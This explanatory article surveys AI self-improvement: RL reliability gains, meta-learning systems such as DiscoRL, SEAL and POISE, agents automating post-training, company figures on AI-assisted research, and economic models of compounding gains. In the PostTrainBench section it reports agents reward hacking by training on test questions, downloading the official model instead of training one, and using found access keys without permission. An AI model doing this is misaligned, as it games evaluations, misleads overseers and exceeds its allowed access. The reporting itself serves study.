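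STaR's average accuracy rose by 5.6 points in the same run that lost 106 problems, so the average hid the losses. Many of the losses were large, with 58 of the 106 exceeding any change seen between two tests of the untrained model. "Lost" means that the model solved a problem less reliably, not that it could no longer solve it. These problems are also unusually likely to cross the threshold, so the rate of losses would probably be lower on an ordinary set. The study has no fair count of losses from distillation, because the distilled model copied its teacher's wordy style and often ran out of space before giving an answer.

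Xu and colleagues tested one model family for about 270 training steps, using LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. They say their results apply only to the short kind of training they tested, and ProRL's training is much longer.

### What would count as a new ability?

Language models give almost every possible answer some probability, so a claim that the base model can't solve a problem has to specify a number of attempts. If the model fails all *N* attempts, we can be 95% confident that its success rate is below about 3/*N*. That is about 2.3% after 128 failures, 0.2% after 1,408 and 0.04% after 8,192.

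A convincing example of a new ability would be a type of problem that the trained model solves often but the base model never solves by sound reasoning, even with clear instructions about format and thousands of attempts. The result should hold when researchers repeat the measurement, and the gain should be larger than any gain an untrained model appears to make. To count as self-improvement, the gain should also come from training data that contains no solutions from a stronger model.

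AlphaZero passes this test. Its network started with random weights and would not have beaten Stockfish in any feasible number of games, but after training it did, so reinforcement learning can create abilities. Yue and colleagues suggest that language is harder because there are vastly more possible answers than moves in Go. A model needs its pretraining to find any correct answers, and reinforcement learning then tends to keep it close to what it already does.

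No language model in these studies clearly passes. ProRL comes closest, on the three kinds of puzzle where it kept its lead, although a lead at a large *k* doesn't mean that the base model always fails. The models had at most 32 billion weights, so the results are weak evidence about the largest ones.

### Why reliability still matters

A person who asks a question once needs a high pass@1. A model that answers correctly once in 1,000 attempts is useless to someone who can't tell which answer is correct. Even with an automatic checker, finding a correct answer takes 1,000 attempts on average, compared with two for a model that succeeds half the time.

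Better reliability also gives the next round of training more to learn from. With 16 attempts per group, GRPO can learn from only 1.6% of groups at a success rate of 0.1%, but from 81% at a success rate of 10%. If the model then begins to solve similar but harder problems occasionally, the next round can work on those. Repeated rounds could in this way take a model far beyond where it began, even if each round only improves reliability, as in the 20-step example.

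This works only if the gains spread to harder problems faster than training removes rare solutions. Cai and colleagues' results give a rough idea of whether that happens. They counted how many of 1,948 training problems three of their models still failed to solve in 256 attempts:

| Model | Before training | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61 | 49 | 46 | 51 |
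| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 113 | 41 | 43 | 45 |
| Qwen3-8B | 88 | 71 | 58 | 48 |

Only Qwen3-8B kept improving through all three rounds. The other two models made nearly all their progress in the first round, even though the teacher supplied new solutions in every round.

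## How does meta-learning improve the learning process itself?

Every training method described so far uses an update rule that people chose in advance. GRPO, for example, turns rewards into weight changes the same way throughout a training run, however well that has worked. Meta-learning also adjusts the learning procedure, based on the results that procedure produces.

Meta-learning improves the learning process through two nested loops. In the *inner loop*, a model trains on one task. The *outer loop* runs the inner loop on many tasks, measures how well each resulting model performs, and adjusts how the model learns in the inner loop.

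### MAML with a single weight

Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which Chelsea Finn, Pieter Abbeel and Sergey Levine introduced in 2017, looks for starting weights from which one or a few steps of ordinary training work well on any task in a collection. With one step, the objective is to minimise

Σ_i *L_i*(θ − α∇*L_i*(θ))

where *L_i* is the error on task *i* and α is the size of the step. The expression in brackets gives the weights after the step, so the outer loop judges a starting point by the error that remains after learning. It measures that error on examples the inner step did not use, so memorising the practice examples doesn't help.

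Suppose the model has a single weight, θ, and each task is to match a target, *c*, with an error of (θ − *c*)²/2. The slope of the error is θ − *c*, so one step multiplies the distance to the target by 1 − α. If α is 0.5, each step halves the distance. With two tasks whose targets are 2 and 6, a model that starts at 0 ends up 1 and 3 away from the targets after one step, for an average error of 2.5. A model that starts at 4 ends up 1 away from both, for an average error of 0.5, which is the lowest possible from any starting point.

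The outer loop can also learn α. Here it would find α = 1, which makes the remaining distance zero, so the model solves every such task in one step from any starting point.

The learned step size, α = 1, was perfect for the tasks it was learned from, but it is worse than no learning at all on a task whose error curve is four times as steep, 4(θ − *c*)²/2. One step leaves a distance of (1 − 4α)(θ − *c*), which at α = 1 is −3(θ − *c*). The model overshoots and lands three times as far away on the other side. After five steps it is 243 times as far away as when it began.

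Including both kinds of task in the outer loop helps only partly. If the two kinds are equally common and the model starts equally far from the target on both, the best single α is about 0.26, which removes 95% of the distance on steep tasks but only 26% on the original tasks. Noise also lowers the best α, which falls from 1 to 0.5 on the original tasks if each observed target has a random error as large as the model's typical distance from the true target.

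The same problem comes up in psychology. *Two time scales of adaptation in human learning rates* describes a standard model of how people learn the value of an option, in which each new reward moves the estimate by a fraction α of the difference between the reward and the estimate. The best α depends on the environment, and the paper cites theories that people adjust their α accordingly.

A learner with a memory could do better than any fixed α. It could compare the slope before and after its first step, work out how sharply the curve bends, and land exactly on the target with its second step. Some researchers have therefore used the outer loop to learn a whole update rule instead of a few numbers.

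### Four things an outer loop can learn

MAML learns a starting point, and its inner loop then uses ordinary gradient descent. An outer loop can instead learn an *optimiser*, which decides how far to move each weight. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (Luo and Li, 2026) describes one example, OPEN, a neural network that sets these steps using statistics about the gradients, how far training has progressed, and signs that the learner is losing its capacity to change. The objective still comes from PPO.

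A learned *update rule* can also determine what the learner should predict and what it should aim for. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) introduced a method for learning such a rule.

The fourth possibility is a policy that adapts to a task without changing its weights. In RL² (Duan et al., 2016), the policy is a network with an internal memory. At each step it receives its previous action and reward along with the new observation. The memory carries over between attempts at one task and resets when the task changes. The outer loop uses ordinary reinforcement learning to adjust the weights so that the total reward over all the attempts increases.

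Suppose one of two slot machines pays out 90% of the time and the other 10%, and the network doesn't know which is which. Its first pull wins half the time. If it has learned to stay after a win and switch after a loss, its second pull wins 82% of the time. But if the machines secretly swapped places after every pull, its second pull would win only 18% of the time. Like the learned step size, the learned way of adapting works on tasks that resemble those in the outer loop.

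Robots use a similar method. *Meta reinforcement learning for robust quadruped locomotion under joint failures* describes an earlier controller that uses a context-encoding network to adapt a four-legged robot's gait to locked motors.

### DiscoRL, a learned reinforcement learning algorithm

*Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, describes the most ambitious learned update rule so far, which comes from Google DeepMind.

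In a hand-designed algorithm, people decide what the agent should predict, such as the total future reward of a move, and how the predictions should affect the policy. A DiscoRL agent also makes predictions that have no assigned meaning at first. A second neural network, the *meta-network*, receives the agent's actions, rewards and predictions, and sets targets for the agent's action probabilities and predictions. Gradient descent then moves the agent's outputs towards these targets. Since the meta-network starts with random weights, the first agents learn nothing useful.

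In the outer loop, a large population of agents shares one meta-network while each agent plays its own game. The system estimates how well the agents perform after their updates and calculates how a small change to the meta-network would have improved that performance. Calculating this *meta-gradient* takes a lot of computing resources because the system has to trace the effect of each change through the agents' weight updates. DeepMind's engineers developed several memory-saving methods to make the calculation feasible.

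Oh and colleagues found that, during this process, the extra predictions came to indicate what would happen in the near future, such as whether a large reward was coming and how random the policy would become.

DeepMind produced two main versions of the rule. The outer loop trained Disco57 on 57 Atari games. For Disco103, it added the ProcGen games, which have program-generated levels, and DMLab-30, a set of tasks in three-dimensional worlds. In each test, the frozen rule trained new agents from scratch.

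| Rule | Environments in the outer loop | Tests on environments outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Disco57 | Atari | ProcGen, DMLab-30, Crafter, NetHack, Sokoban |
| Disco103 | Atari, ProcGen, DMLab-30 | Crafter, NetHack, Sokoban |

Oh and colleagues report that the rules outperformed or were competitive with the best existing algorithms on several benchmarks, including some that the outer loop had not used. The rules also improved as the number and variety of environments increased. These results are strong evidence that a program can find a better general learning rule than people had written for this kind of task. Disco103's scores on Atari and ProcGen are weaker evidence of generality because the outer loop had tuned the rule on those games.

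Gaspard (2026) reports in *GREMLIN* that finding Disco103 took 2,048 of Google's TPU v3 cores for 60 hours (about 123,000 core-hours), and that Disco57 needed about 600 million steps of play per game to reach its best form (roughly 34 billion in total). A company would recover the cost of this much computing only by using the rule to train many agents.

### How the rule does in unfamiliar conditions

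DeepMind released Disco103, which let other researchers test it. Their tests are small and mostly use simple games, but they show how much the rule depends on conditions.

Disco103 has its own memory, which carries over from one update to the next while the rule's weights stay fixed. It resembles RL² in this respect, except that Disco103 is a learning rule. Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, tested this memory on Catch, a game of catching a falling ball, by multiplying all rewards by a constant. With its memory intact, the rule worked well at every scale tested, from one-thousandth to a thousand times the normal reward. When Luo reset the memory after every update, the rule worked well only at normal rewards and above. The memory seems to help the rule adjust to reward size, as a self-correcting step size would.

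A memory can hurt an agent's performance if it was formed under conditions that don't match the current task. Luo took a memory from a high-reward game and gave it to new agents playing a low-reward one. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is perfect play, these agents scored 0.53 when the memory could keep changing and 0.02 when Luo held it fixed. Agents given a memory from a game with the same low rewards scored about 0.9 either way.

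Luo also found that DQN, a hand-designed algorithm that DeepMind published in 2015, recovered slightly better than Disco103 after the controls in Catch were reversed partway through training. In this comparison, both stored the same amount of old experience. Disco103 had seemed to recover much better when DQN learned from a larger store, much of which was misleading after the reversal. On a task with a reward that is hard to find, Disco103 reached the same level of difficulty as DQN and another hand-designed algorithm.

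Gaspard asked whether the outer loop needs games that people designed. GREMLIN uses DiscoRL's method on 16 games whose rules and rewards come from random neural networks, with about 225 million steps of play. The resulting rule beat its untrained starting version on all 26 games in the tests. This table gives the average scores on the six that people had designed, where higher (or less negative) is better:

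| Game | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

GREMLIN shows that random games can improve a learning rule, but it does not yet show that they can produce a competitive one. Its results were also inconsistent. On Space Invaders, three of its five agents scored between 271 and 284, and the other two scored 19 and 34.

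Disco103 lost to a 2015 algorithm on four of the six games, but these agents were small networks that trained for only 4 million steps, and on the Atari games they read the console's memory instead of the screen. The outer loop that produced Disco103 used larger agents that learned from images over 20 to 200 million steps. The results don't contradict DeepMind's, but they suggest that the rule's advantage may not carry over to small agents with little training.

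DeepMind found the rule using agents that learned alone, so adding a partner that is also learning is a further change from those conditions. In one of Luo and Li's navigation tasks, teams using Disco103 improved by 1.07 points. But when they paired a trained agent with the original, untrained version of its partner, the pair did 0.12 points worse than before training. The team's improvement had hidden the agent's decline because it included the partner's learning and the two agents' adjustment to each other.

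In Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, agents trained with the update rule earned 9.96 points with unfamiliar partners, compared with 2.99 for agents trained with MAPPO, a version of PPO for teams. The two systems also differed in their networks and stored data, so the update rule may not be the only reason for the gap.

### SEAL and text worth studying

In language models, the inner loop can be a short round of fine-tuning, and the outer loop can teach the model to write better material for it. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, call their version SEAL. In its main experiment, the loops work as follows:

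1. The model reads a passage and writes a *self-edit*, which here is a list of the passage's implications.
2. A copy of the model fine-tunes on this text.
3. The copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. After trying several self-edits per passage, the outer loop fine-tunes the original model to write more like the ones whose copies scored best.

Step 4 uses ReST-EM because GRPO and PPO were unstable here. The value of a self-edit depends on the model trained on it. A self-edit that improves the current model may be useless for a later version, so each round needs new scores.

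On questions from SQuAD, a reading test based on Wikipedia, accuracy rose from 33.5% after training on the passage alone to 47.0% with SEAL. This gain combines the effect of the outer loop with that of restating a passage in several ways, which can help even without an outer loop. Training on the model's own text also improved accuracy more than training on text from GPT-4.1.

A second experiment separates them. A model with 1 billion weights saw a few examples of a visual puzzle from the ARC benchmark and chose how to train on them, including which rotations or reflections to add and what learning rate to use. Without training on the examples, it solved none of the test puzzles. With self-edits generated before the outer loop, it succeeded in 20% of attempts, and with self-edits generated after the loop, it succeeded in 72.5%. The test covered only eight puzzles with five self-edits each,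 so the successes numbered 8 and 29 out of 40. The researchers had also picked puzzles that the model could solve with good settings. A configuration tuned by people did better than the model's self-edits.

Zweiger and colleagues also found that when SEAL applied one self-edit after another, the model's accuracy on earlier passages gradually declined. This is unsurprising because the reward depends only on questions about the current passage, so it doesn't penalize self-edits that damage other knowledge. An outer loop could test older passages too, but this would add to the already heavy computation. Each self-edit takes about 30 to 45 seconds to evaluate because it requires training and testing a separate copy of the model.

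SEAL's model can choose what to study, but people supply the passages, the questions and the correct answers. A person also writes the instruction that tells the model what kind of text to produce, such as "list the implications" or "rewrite the passage". In *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, Cheong, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave the model somewhat more control by having it write these instructions itself and choose some of the training settings.

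The model's accuracy with its own instructions peaked at 45.1%, compared with 50.3% for the best human instruction, which was to rewrite the passage. It reached that peak when it was shown the best and worst earlier instructions. Without this record, it did about as well as with the weaker human instruction, which was to write implications. With or without the record, the model soon began proposing nearly the same instruction repeatedly, and the record sometimes sped this up. The outer loop lost variety much as the self-trained models in earlier sections did, and the researchers suggest rewarding novelty.

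### Meta-TTL and learning between attempts

*META-TTL* (Lou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps all the weights fixed and uses the outer loop to change only text. TTL stands for "test-time learning", which here means improving over repeated attempts at the same task.

In Meta-TTL, an *actor* model plays a text adventure game six times. After each game, a second model, the *meta-agent*, reads what happened and rewrites the actor's instructions for the next one. The meta-agent has its own instructions, the *meta-prompt*, for diagnosing failures and giving advice. People normally write this kind of prompt by hand. In Meta-TTL, a third model reads the record of a whole session and proposes a revised meta-prompt, which replaces the old one if it leads to more learning on a set of validation tasks.

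The measure of learning gives more weight to later attempts:

score = Σ_k *k* · *J_k* / (*J*_max · Σ_k *k*)

where *J_k* is the reward on attempt *k* and *J*_max is the highest possible reward. If an actor earns 10%, 20% and 60% of the maximum in three attempts, it scores 38%. The same results in reverse order score 22%, although the plain average is 30% both times. Without this weighting, a meta-prompt could do well by helping the actor start strongly and then teaching it nothing.

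On three games that the outer loop had never used, Meta-TTL scored 0.414 on average. The best competing method scored 0.325, and the same two models with an unoptimised meta-prompt scored 0.286. The last comparison is the most informative because only the meta-prompt differs. The benefit was uneven, however. On the game Zork 3, Meta-TTL scored 0.427 and the best competitor scored 0.423. On the kinds of task used for meta-training, Lou and colleagues also report gains over the best competing method of 12% for web browsing and more than 10% for customer service.

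These results suggest that advice about how to learn from failure can carry over from one game to another. Lou and colleagues note that some researchers consider a language model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt a form of meta-learning acquired during pretraining. On that view, Meta-TTL adds an outer loop to a model that can already adapt as RL² does. The meta-prompt is ordinary text, so a person can read it and reject it, which is much harder with the weights of DiscoRL's meta-network.

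### POISE and the search for a better GRPO

A language model can also write the learning algorithm. *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes POISE, a system that starts from GRPO and looks for improvements. Google's Gemini 3 Pro proposes a change, writes the code and checks that the code matches the proposal. POISE then uses the new algorithm to train a small mathematics model with 1.5 billion weights on 5,000 problems, and tests the model. Gemini analyses the results and adds its conclusions to an archive that guides later proposals.

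The search tested GRPO and 63 variants. The best variant raised the overall score, a weighted average of six mathematics tests, from 47.8 to 52.5. It descended from a variant that scored 44.2, worse than GRPO. In 11 of 21 rounds, the variant that led to the best descendant was not the highest-scoring one available, so a search that kept only the highest-scoring variant could have missed the best results.

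The size of the gain is doubtful. With 32 attempts per problem, the best variant solved 13 of the 30 problems in the 2025 AIME, compared with 8 for GRPO. That five-problem difference accounts for about 3.3 of the 4.6 points gained. On two of the other tests, the variant did very slightly worse than GRPO.

The search also used this overall score to decide which variants to develop, so the winner's score is partly luck. If all 63 variants were equally good and their scores varied randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the highest score would still be about 2.3 points above the average. A fair estimate would need new training runs with the winning algorithm, evaluated on tests not used in the search.

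One of the supposed discoveries is also less new than it sounds. The paper credits part of the gain to "analytic-variance scaling", which divides each advantage by

σ = √(mean of *R*² − (mean of *R*)²)

This is the usual shortcut for calculating a standard deviation, which GRPO already divides by. For the earlier group with two correct answers out of eight, both methods give 0.433. The formulas differ only in how they avoid dividing by a number close to zero. The change did matter relative to the variant's parent, which used a single scale for the whole batch. But the variant's advantage over GRPO probably came from something else, such as a stricter penalty for bad formatting, a change to the setting that controls randomness, or chance. Xia and colleagues say the gain reflects several changes made together.

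The other main change, *validity masking*, addresses a fault in GRPO, which can reinforce a wrong answer because others in its group are badly formatted. Suppose a badly formatted answer gets −1, a well-formatted wrong answer 0 and a correct one 1. In a group with four badly formatted answers and four well-formatted wrong ones, the average is −0.5, so GRPO gives each well-formatted wrong answer an advantage of +1. Validity masking calculates the average from the well-formatted answers alone, so these wrong answers would get an advantage of zero.

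People can steer the search with ordinary instructions. When Xia and colleagues asked for algorithms that shortened the model's answers without reducing accuracy, one variant cut their average length by 29% and still scored 51.7.

POISE is one of several ways to search for algorithms. DiscoRL follows a gradient computed through the agents' weight updates, so those updates must be differentiable, although the games need not be. POISE needs only the result of running the code. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* that researchers had rarely compared such methods.

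### Can the outer loop improve itself?

In each of these systems, something fixed still directs the outer loop:

| Method | What the outer loop changes | What makes the changes |
|---|---|---|
| MAML | starting weights | gradient descent |
| RL² | weights of a policy with memory | ordinary reinforcement learning |
| DiscoRL | the meta-network | gradient descent |
| SEAL | how the model writes training text | ReST-EM |
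| Meta-TTL | the meta-prompt | a frozen model and a fixed test for accepting changes |
| POISE | the training algorithm's code | a frozen model with a growing archive |

Improvement can compound only if the outer loop uses what it produces. DiscoRL doesn't do this. It uses the rule it finds to train game-playing agents, but trains the meta-network with an ordinary gradient method. POISE finds algorithms for training a small mathematics model, and these don't improve Gemini, which proposes them. POISE's archive makes Gemini's later proposals better informed, but Gemini itself stays the same.

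SEAL comes closest to improving the learning process itself. Its outer loop trains the same model that writes the self-edits, so each round can start with better self-edits than the last. But the model can't change the outer loop's training algorithm (ReST-EM), the reward or the questions. Even in Cheong and colleagues' version, the model could choose its training text and some settings, but not the type of training.

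A third loop could in principle improve the second, but it would multiply the computation required. One POISE search requires 64 complete training runs, so comparing ten ways of conducting the search would take 640, and more to rule out luck. The third loop would also need its own update rule and measure of success. At some level, either people have to supply both, or the system has to use a procedure to modify that same procedure. A later section covers this second option.

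Chen and colleagues distinguish *bounded self-refinement*, which improves a system against a fixed outside evaluator, from *open-ended* self-improvement, which also changes the criteria or machinery of improvement and has no fixed outside standard. Meta-learning falls between the two because it changes the machinery, sometimes extensively, but in all the systems above, people set the criterion and the system does not change it, whether it is a game score, a set of answers or a weighted average of six tests.

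## How far does AI development already combine these methods?

AI agents can now do much of a language model's *post-training*, the stage after pretraining that turns a base model into a useful assistant. An agent writes or selects the training data, chooses between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, starts the run, scores the result and decides what to try next. One project can therefore combine self-generated data, automated evaluation, reinforcement learning and a search for better ways to train.

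POISE searched for a better training algorithm by testing each candidate on a model with 1.5 billion weights. A-Evolve-Training, which researchers at Amazon built, works on a model 20 times as large and can change most of the training recipe, including the data.

### A-Evolve-Training, round by round

Shi, He and colleagues (2026), in *A-Evolve-Training*, describe how they entered the system in a public competition run by the chip company NVIDIA. Every entrant starts from the same 30-billion-weight Nemotron model and tries to make it better at logic puzzles, which require finding a hidden rule and applying it. The system ran for four rounds, each with the same steps:

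1. Eight identical coding agents each receive a copy of the same starting workspace. One keeps the standard recipe, to show how much scores vary by chance. The other seven each explore a different kind of change, such as the mix of training data or the training schedule.
2. Each agent edits the recipe, trains a model, fixes whatever breaks and scores the result on an internal *development* test.
3. A collector agent combines the eight results with scores from the competition's public leaderboard in a report.
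4. A *meta agent* reads the report and rewrites the search policy, which tells the next round's agents which settings to adopt, what to explore and what to leave alone.

The workers start each round from the original workspace, with no memory of earlier rounds. Only text carries over, mainly the search policy and a log of findings. The researchers had first tried specialised agents that passed unfinished work to one another, like a human team. That design failed because unnoticed differences built up with each handover, making it impossible to tell which change had improved the score.

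| Round | Development score | Leaderboard score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting recipe | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The best human entry scored 0.87, and the system ranked eighth among roughly 4,000 entries on 1 June 2026.

In round 3, the agents concentrated on equation puzzles, the type the model was worst at. They raised its development score on these puzzles from about 0.65 to as much as 0.82, but the leaderboard score hardly changed. Another experiment gave equation puzzles less weight in training, which lowered the development score on them without lowering the leaderboard score. The meta agent then told the round 4 workers to distrust gains on the development test and look for changes that might lower the development score but raise the leaderboard score, such as rebalancing the types of puzzle. The development score fell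 by 0.04 and the leaderboard score rose by 0.01.

Shi and colleagues call this a discovery, because the system "changed what counted as evidence". But people had given the meta agent fixed instructions, which it could read but not edit. Under these instructions, the leaderboard outranked the development score, a gap between the two was a warning, and the agent should switch to other kinds of change if the leaderboard score stalled for two rounds. The agent did useful research in working out where the development score was misleading, but it used a standard that people had given it.

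People had also chosen the competition and written the starting workspace, which included working code for data preparation, training and evaluation. No one intervened between then and the final entry. As in POISE, the trained model never replaced the agents that ran the process.

The result comes from one campaign with one base model and one benchmark. The last two rounds each added only 0.01, which could be chance. The system also consulted the leaderboard between rounds, so its final score is not a fully independent test. Shi and colleagues also completed runs on Nemotron models with 120 and 550 billion weights, but there were no human entries of that size to compare them with.

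### PostTrainBench and its ten-hour limit

*PostTrainBench* (2026) compares agents by giving each one a small base model, a target test and ten hours on one H100 chip to raise the model's score as far as it can. In March 2026 the best agent's models averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the official versions that the models' developers had trained to follow instructions.

*TrainExplorer* (2026), from November, gives newer results for one of the base models, Qwen3-4B-Base. The table shows four of the seven tests, along with the benchmark's weighted average of all seven:

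| Who trained the model | Using software tools | School maths | Programming | Open-ended requests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (base model) | 0.0 | 21.1 | 6.1 | 0.4 | 4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 47.0 | 51.5 | 29.0 | 37.2 | 30.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.5 | 75.0 | 56.1 | 13.6 | 36.5 |
| Its developers | 84.0 | 82.2 | 70.1 | 49.2 | 44.8 |

These averages aren't directly comparable with the March ones, which covered more than one base model. GPT-5.6 Sol did best on tasks where a program can check the answer. It beat the official model at using tools but was far behind on open-ended requests.

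Each side has an advantage in the comparison with the official model. Its developers were not limited to ten hours on one chip, but they had to produce a single general-purpose model, while an agent can train for one test at a time. The scores show that agents can do a complete post-training job, but not how well a skilled person would do under the same limits.

Some agents engaged in reward hacking by training on the test questions, downloading the official model instead of training their own, or generating data without permission using access keys they had found.

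Better scaffolds have also raised the scores. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes one system that records which data worked in earlier attempts and another that gives the agent explicit procedures for planning, training and evaluation. RSI-Dojo produces many tasks on which a model can practise post-training, so that the skill can be trained into its weights. This comes closer to a self-improvement loop, because the model learns to do the kind of work that produced it.

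### AlphaEvolve and the cost of training

An AI system can also help build its successors by making computing more efficient. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve searches for better programs. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how AlphaEvolve works and uses it to speed up encryption code on Google's AI chips. A person supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator. Language models propose changes to the code, the evaluator runs and scores each version, and the best correct programs go into a database from which the next proposals start. AlphaEvolve keeps some variety in the database so that the search doesn't settle on one approach too early.

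AlphaEvolve has been applied to data-centre job scheduling, circuit design and the *kernels* that multiply matrices, according to *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), a survey of AI agents for science. A kernel is a low-level program that runs on the chip, and matrix multiplication makes up most of the arithmetic in training a neural network. A faster kernel leaves more computing power for experiments or a larger model, so a language model can speed up its successor's training without changing any learning algorithm.

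This kind of gain has a limit. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that a kernel running at 50% efficiency can only become twice as fast. The method also needs an exact evaluator, and writing one can be most of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve for mathematics spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that would lead it to valid solutions.

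### What the AI companies report

Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures on the share of their research that AI systems now do. The companies took these measurements themselves, and outsiders can't check most of the results.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its main codebase in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

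In March 2026 Anthropic also asked 130 research staff how much they produced with its Mythos Preview model compared with working without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has found it hard to get calibrated answers to similar questions, and cites that research in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses an Anthropic risk report from February 2026. But the review also faults Anthropic for overlooking that research could speed up substantially before it is fully automated.

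Anthropic's experiments show more clearly what the models can do:

- Given code that trains a small model, Claude Opus 4 made it run about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. The starting code left a lot of room for improvement, so real training runs would not speed up by anything like this much.
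- Claude agents worked on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They recovered 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had recovered 23% in about a week. The agents used 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing, and their result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.
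- In 129 research sessions where a person had taken a wrong turn, a Claude judge preferred Mythos Preview's suggested next step to the person's 64% of the time. The best model of November 2025 had managed 51%.

The last experiment favours the model, because Anthropic picked moments when the person had gone wrong and because the judge could see how the session ended. At 127 other moments, when the person's next step had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Claude might therefore be a useful check on a researcher's mistakes without being a better researcher.

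OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports a different measure, agent running time. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. This figure counts all running time equally, whether or not the work was useful. People still had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Researchers were running more experiments each than at any time since January 2025, though OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown a lot.

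OpenAI says it now has an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, and it aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. Very little of what its agents wrote was high-level planning.

None of these figures measures how much faster AI is improving as a result. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research institute RAND, finds the size of the acceleration unclear because no company systematically reports how many of its improvements came from AI-generated ideas. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, likewise says the evidence depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies.

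### When gains compound

An AI system that helps to build a better one starts a runaway process only if each gain adds enough to the next.

Suppose the first round of improvement adds 10 points, and each later round adds *r* times the previous gain. If *r* is 0.5, the gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and their total approaches 20. For any *r* below 1, the total approaches 10/(1 − *r*). If *r* is 1 or more, the total grows without limit.

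| *r* | Total after 5 rounds | Total after 10 rounds | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19.4 | 20.0 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 41.0 | 65.1 | 100 |
| 1 | 50.0 | 100.0 | none |
| 1.1 | 61.1 | 159.4 | none |

These cases are hard to distinguish early on. After five rounds, the total for a loop with *r* = 0.9 is two-thirds of the total for a loop with *r* = 1.1, although the first will level off at 100 while the second keeps growing. *r* can also change. It falls when the easy improvements run out, and it could rise if a new model takes over a part of the research that had been slowing down the rest.

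How fast a loop improves also depends on how often its rounds happen. A loop with *r* = 0.5 and monthly rounds gains nearly 20 points in six months. A loop with *r* = 1.1 and yearly rounds gains 10 points in one year and 21 in two, so the compounding loop looks slower for almost two years. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also distinguishes speed from compounding, using a "reproduction number" that compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. Progress can be fast while this number is below 1, and the number can pass 1 before any acceleration is visible.

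### An estimate from economics

Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether AI development has crossed this line. They ask when progress would accelerate by itself, with no growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or training compute. In their model, better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and research effort produces better algorithms. The loop sustains an acceleration if the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

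(*g_A*/*g_R*) · ε_RC · ε_CA > 1

The first is the return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort. The researchers assume that both triple every year, so the ratio is 1. The third, ε_CA, is how much capability rises as algorithms improve. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and get an ε_CA of about 6.5. At that value, tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about 7 points to the score.

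The middle quantity, ε_RC, is how much one more point on the index adds to research effort, and there is almost no direct evidence about it. Given the other two values, it has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15% per point.

Cunningham and colleagues tested this by taking Anthropic's staff survey at face value. They assumed that AI gave no help in February 2025 and had quadrupled output by the time the index had risen 16 points. The sixteenth root of 4 is 1.09, so each point added about 9%, which is below the threshold. Multiplying the three quantities gives about 0.56. If we treat that as *r*, feedback would eventually more than double the effect of any outside improvement, turning an initial gain of 10 into about 23, but the gains would not grow without limit.

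This estimate is sensitive to its assumptions. The fourfold figure is probably too high, and it applies to people's own tasks, while research also depends on computing power. A twofold increase would mean only about 4% per point. But the researchers also list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold each year, not threefold. If only that number changes, the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9%. The calculation also averages over a period in which AI's contribution rose quickly, so the latest models may add more per point than the average.

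Two of the researchers behind the paper, writing for METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. Still, the model shows companies what to measure, such as the share of research spending that goes to running AI agents, for which the researchers found no public data.

### What could hold the loop back

Sceptics of a rapid acceleration usually point first to limited computing power, most of which goes into experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. If agents generate ten times as many ideas but the number of chips stays the same, most of them will have to wait to be tested.

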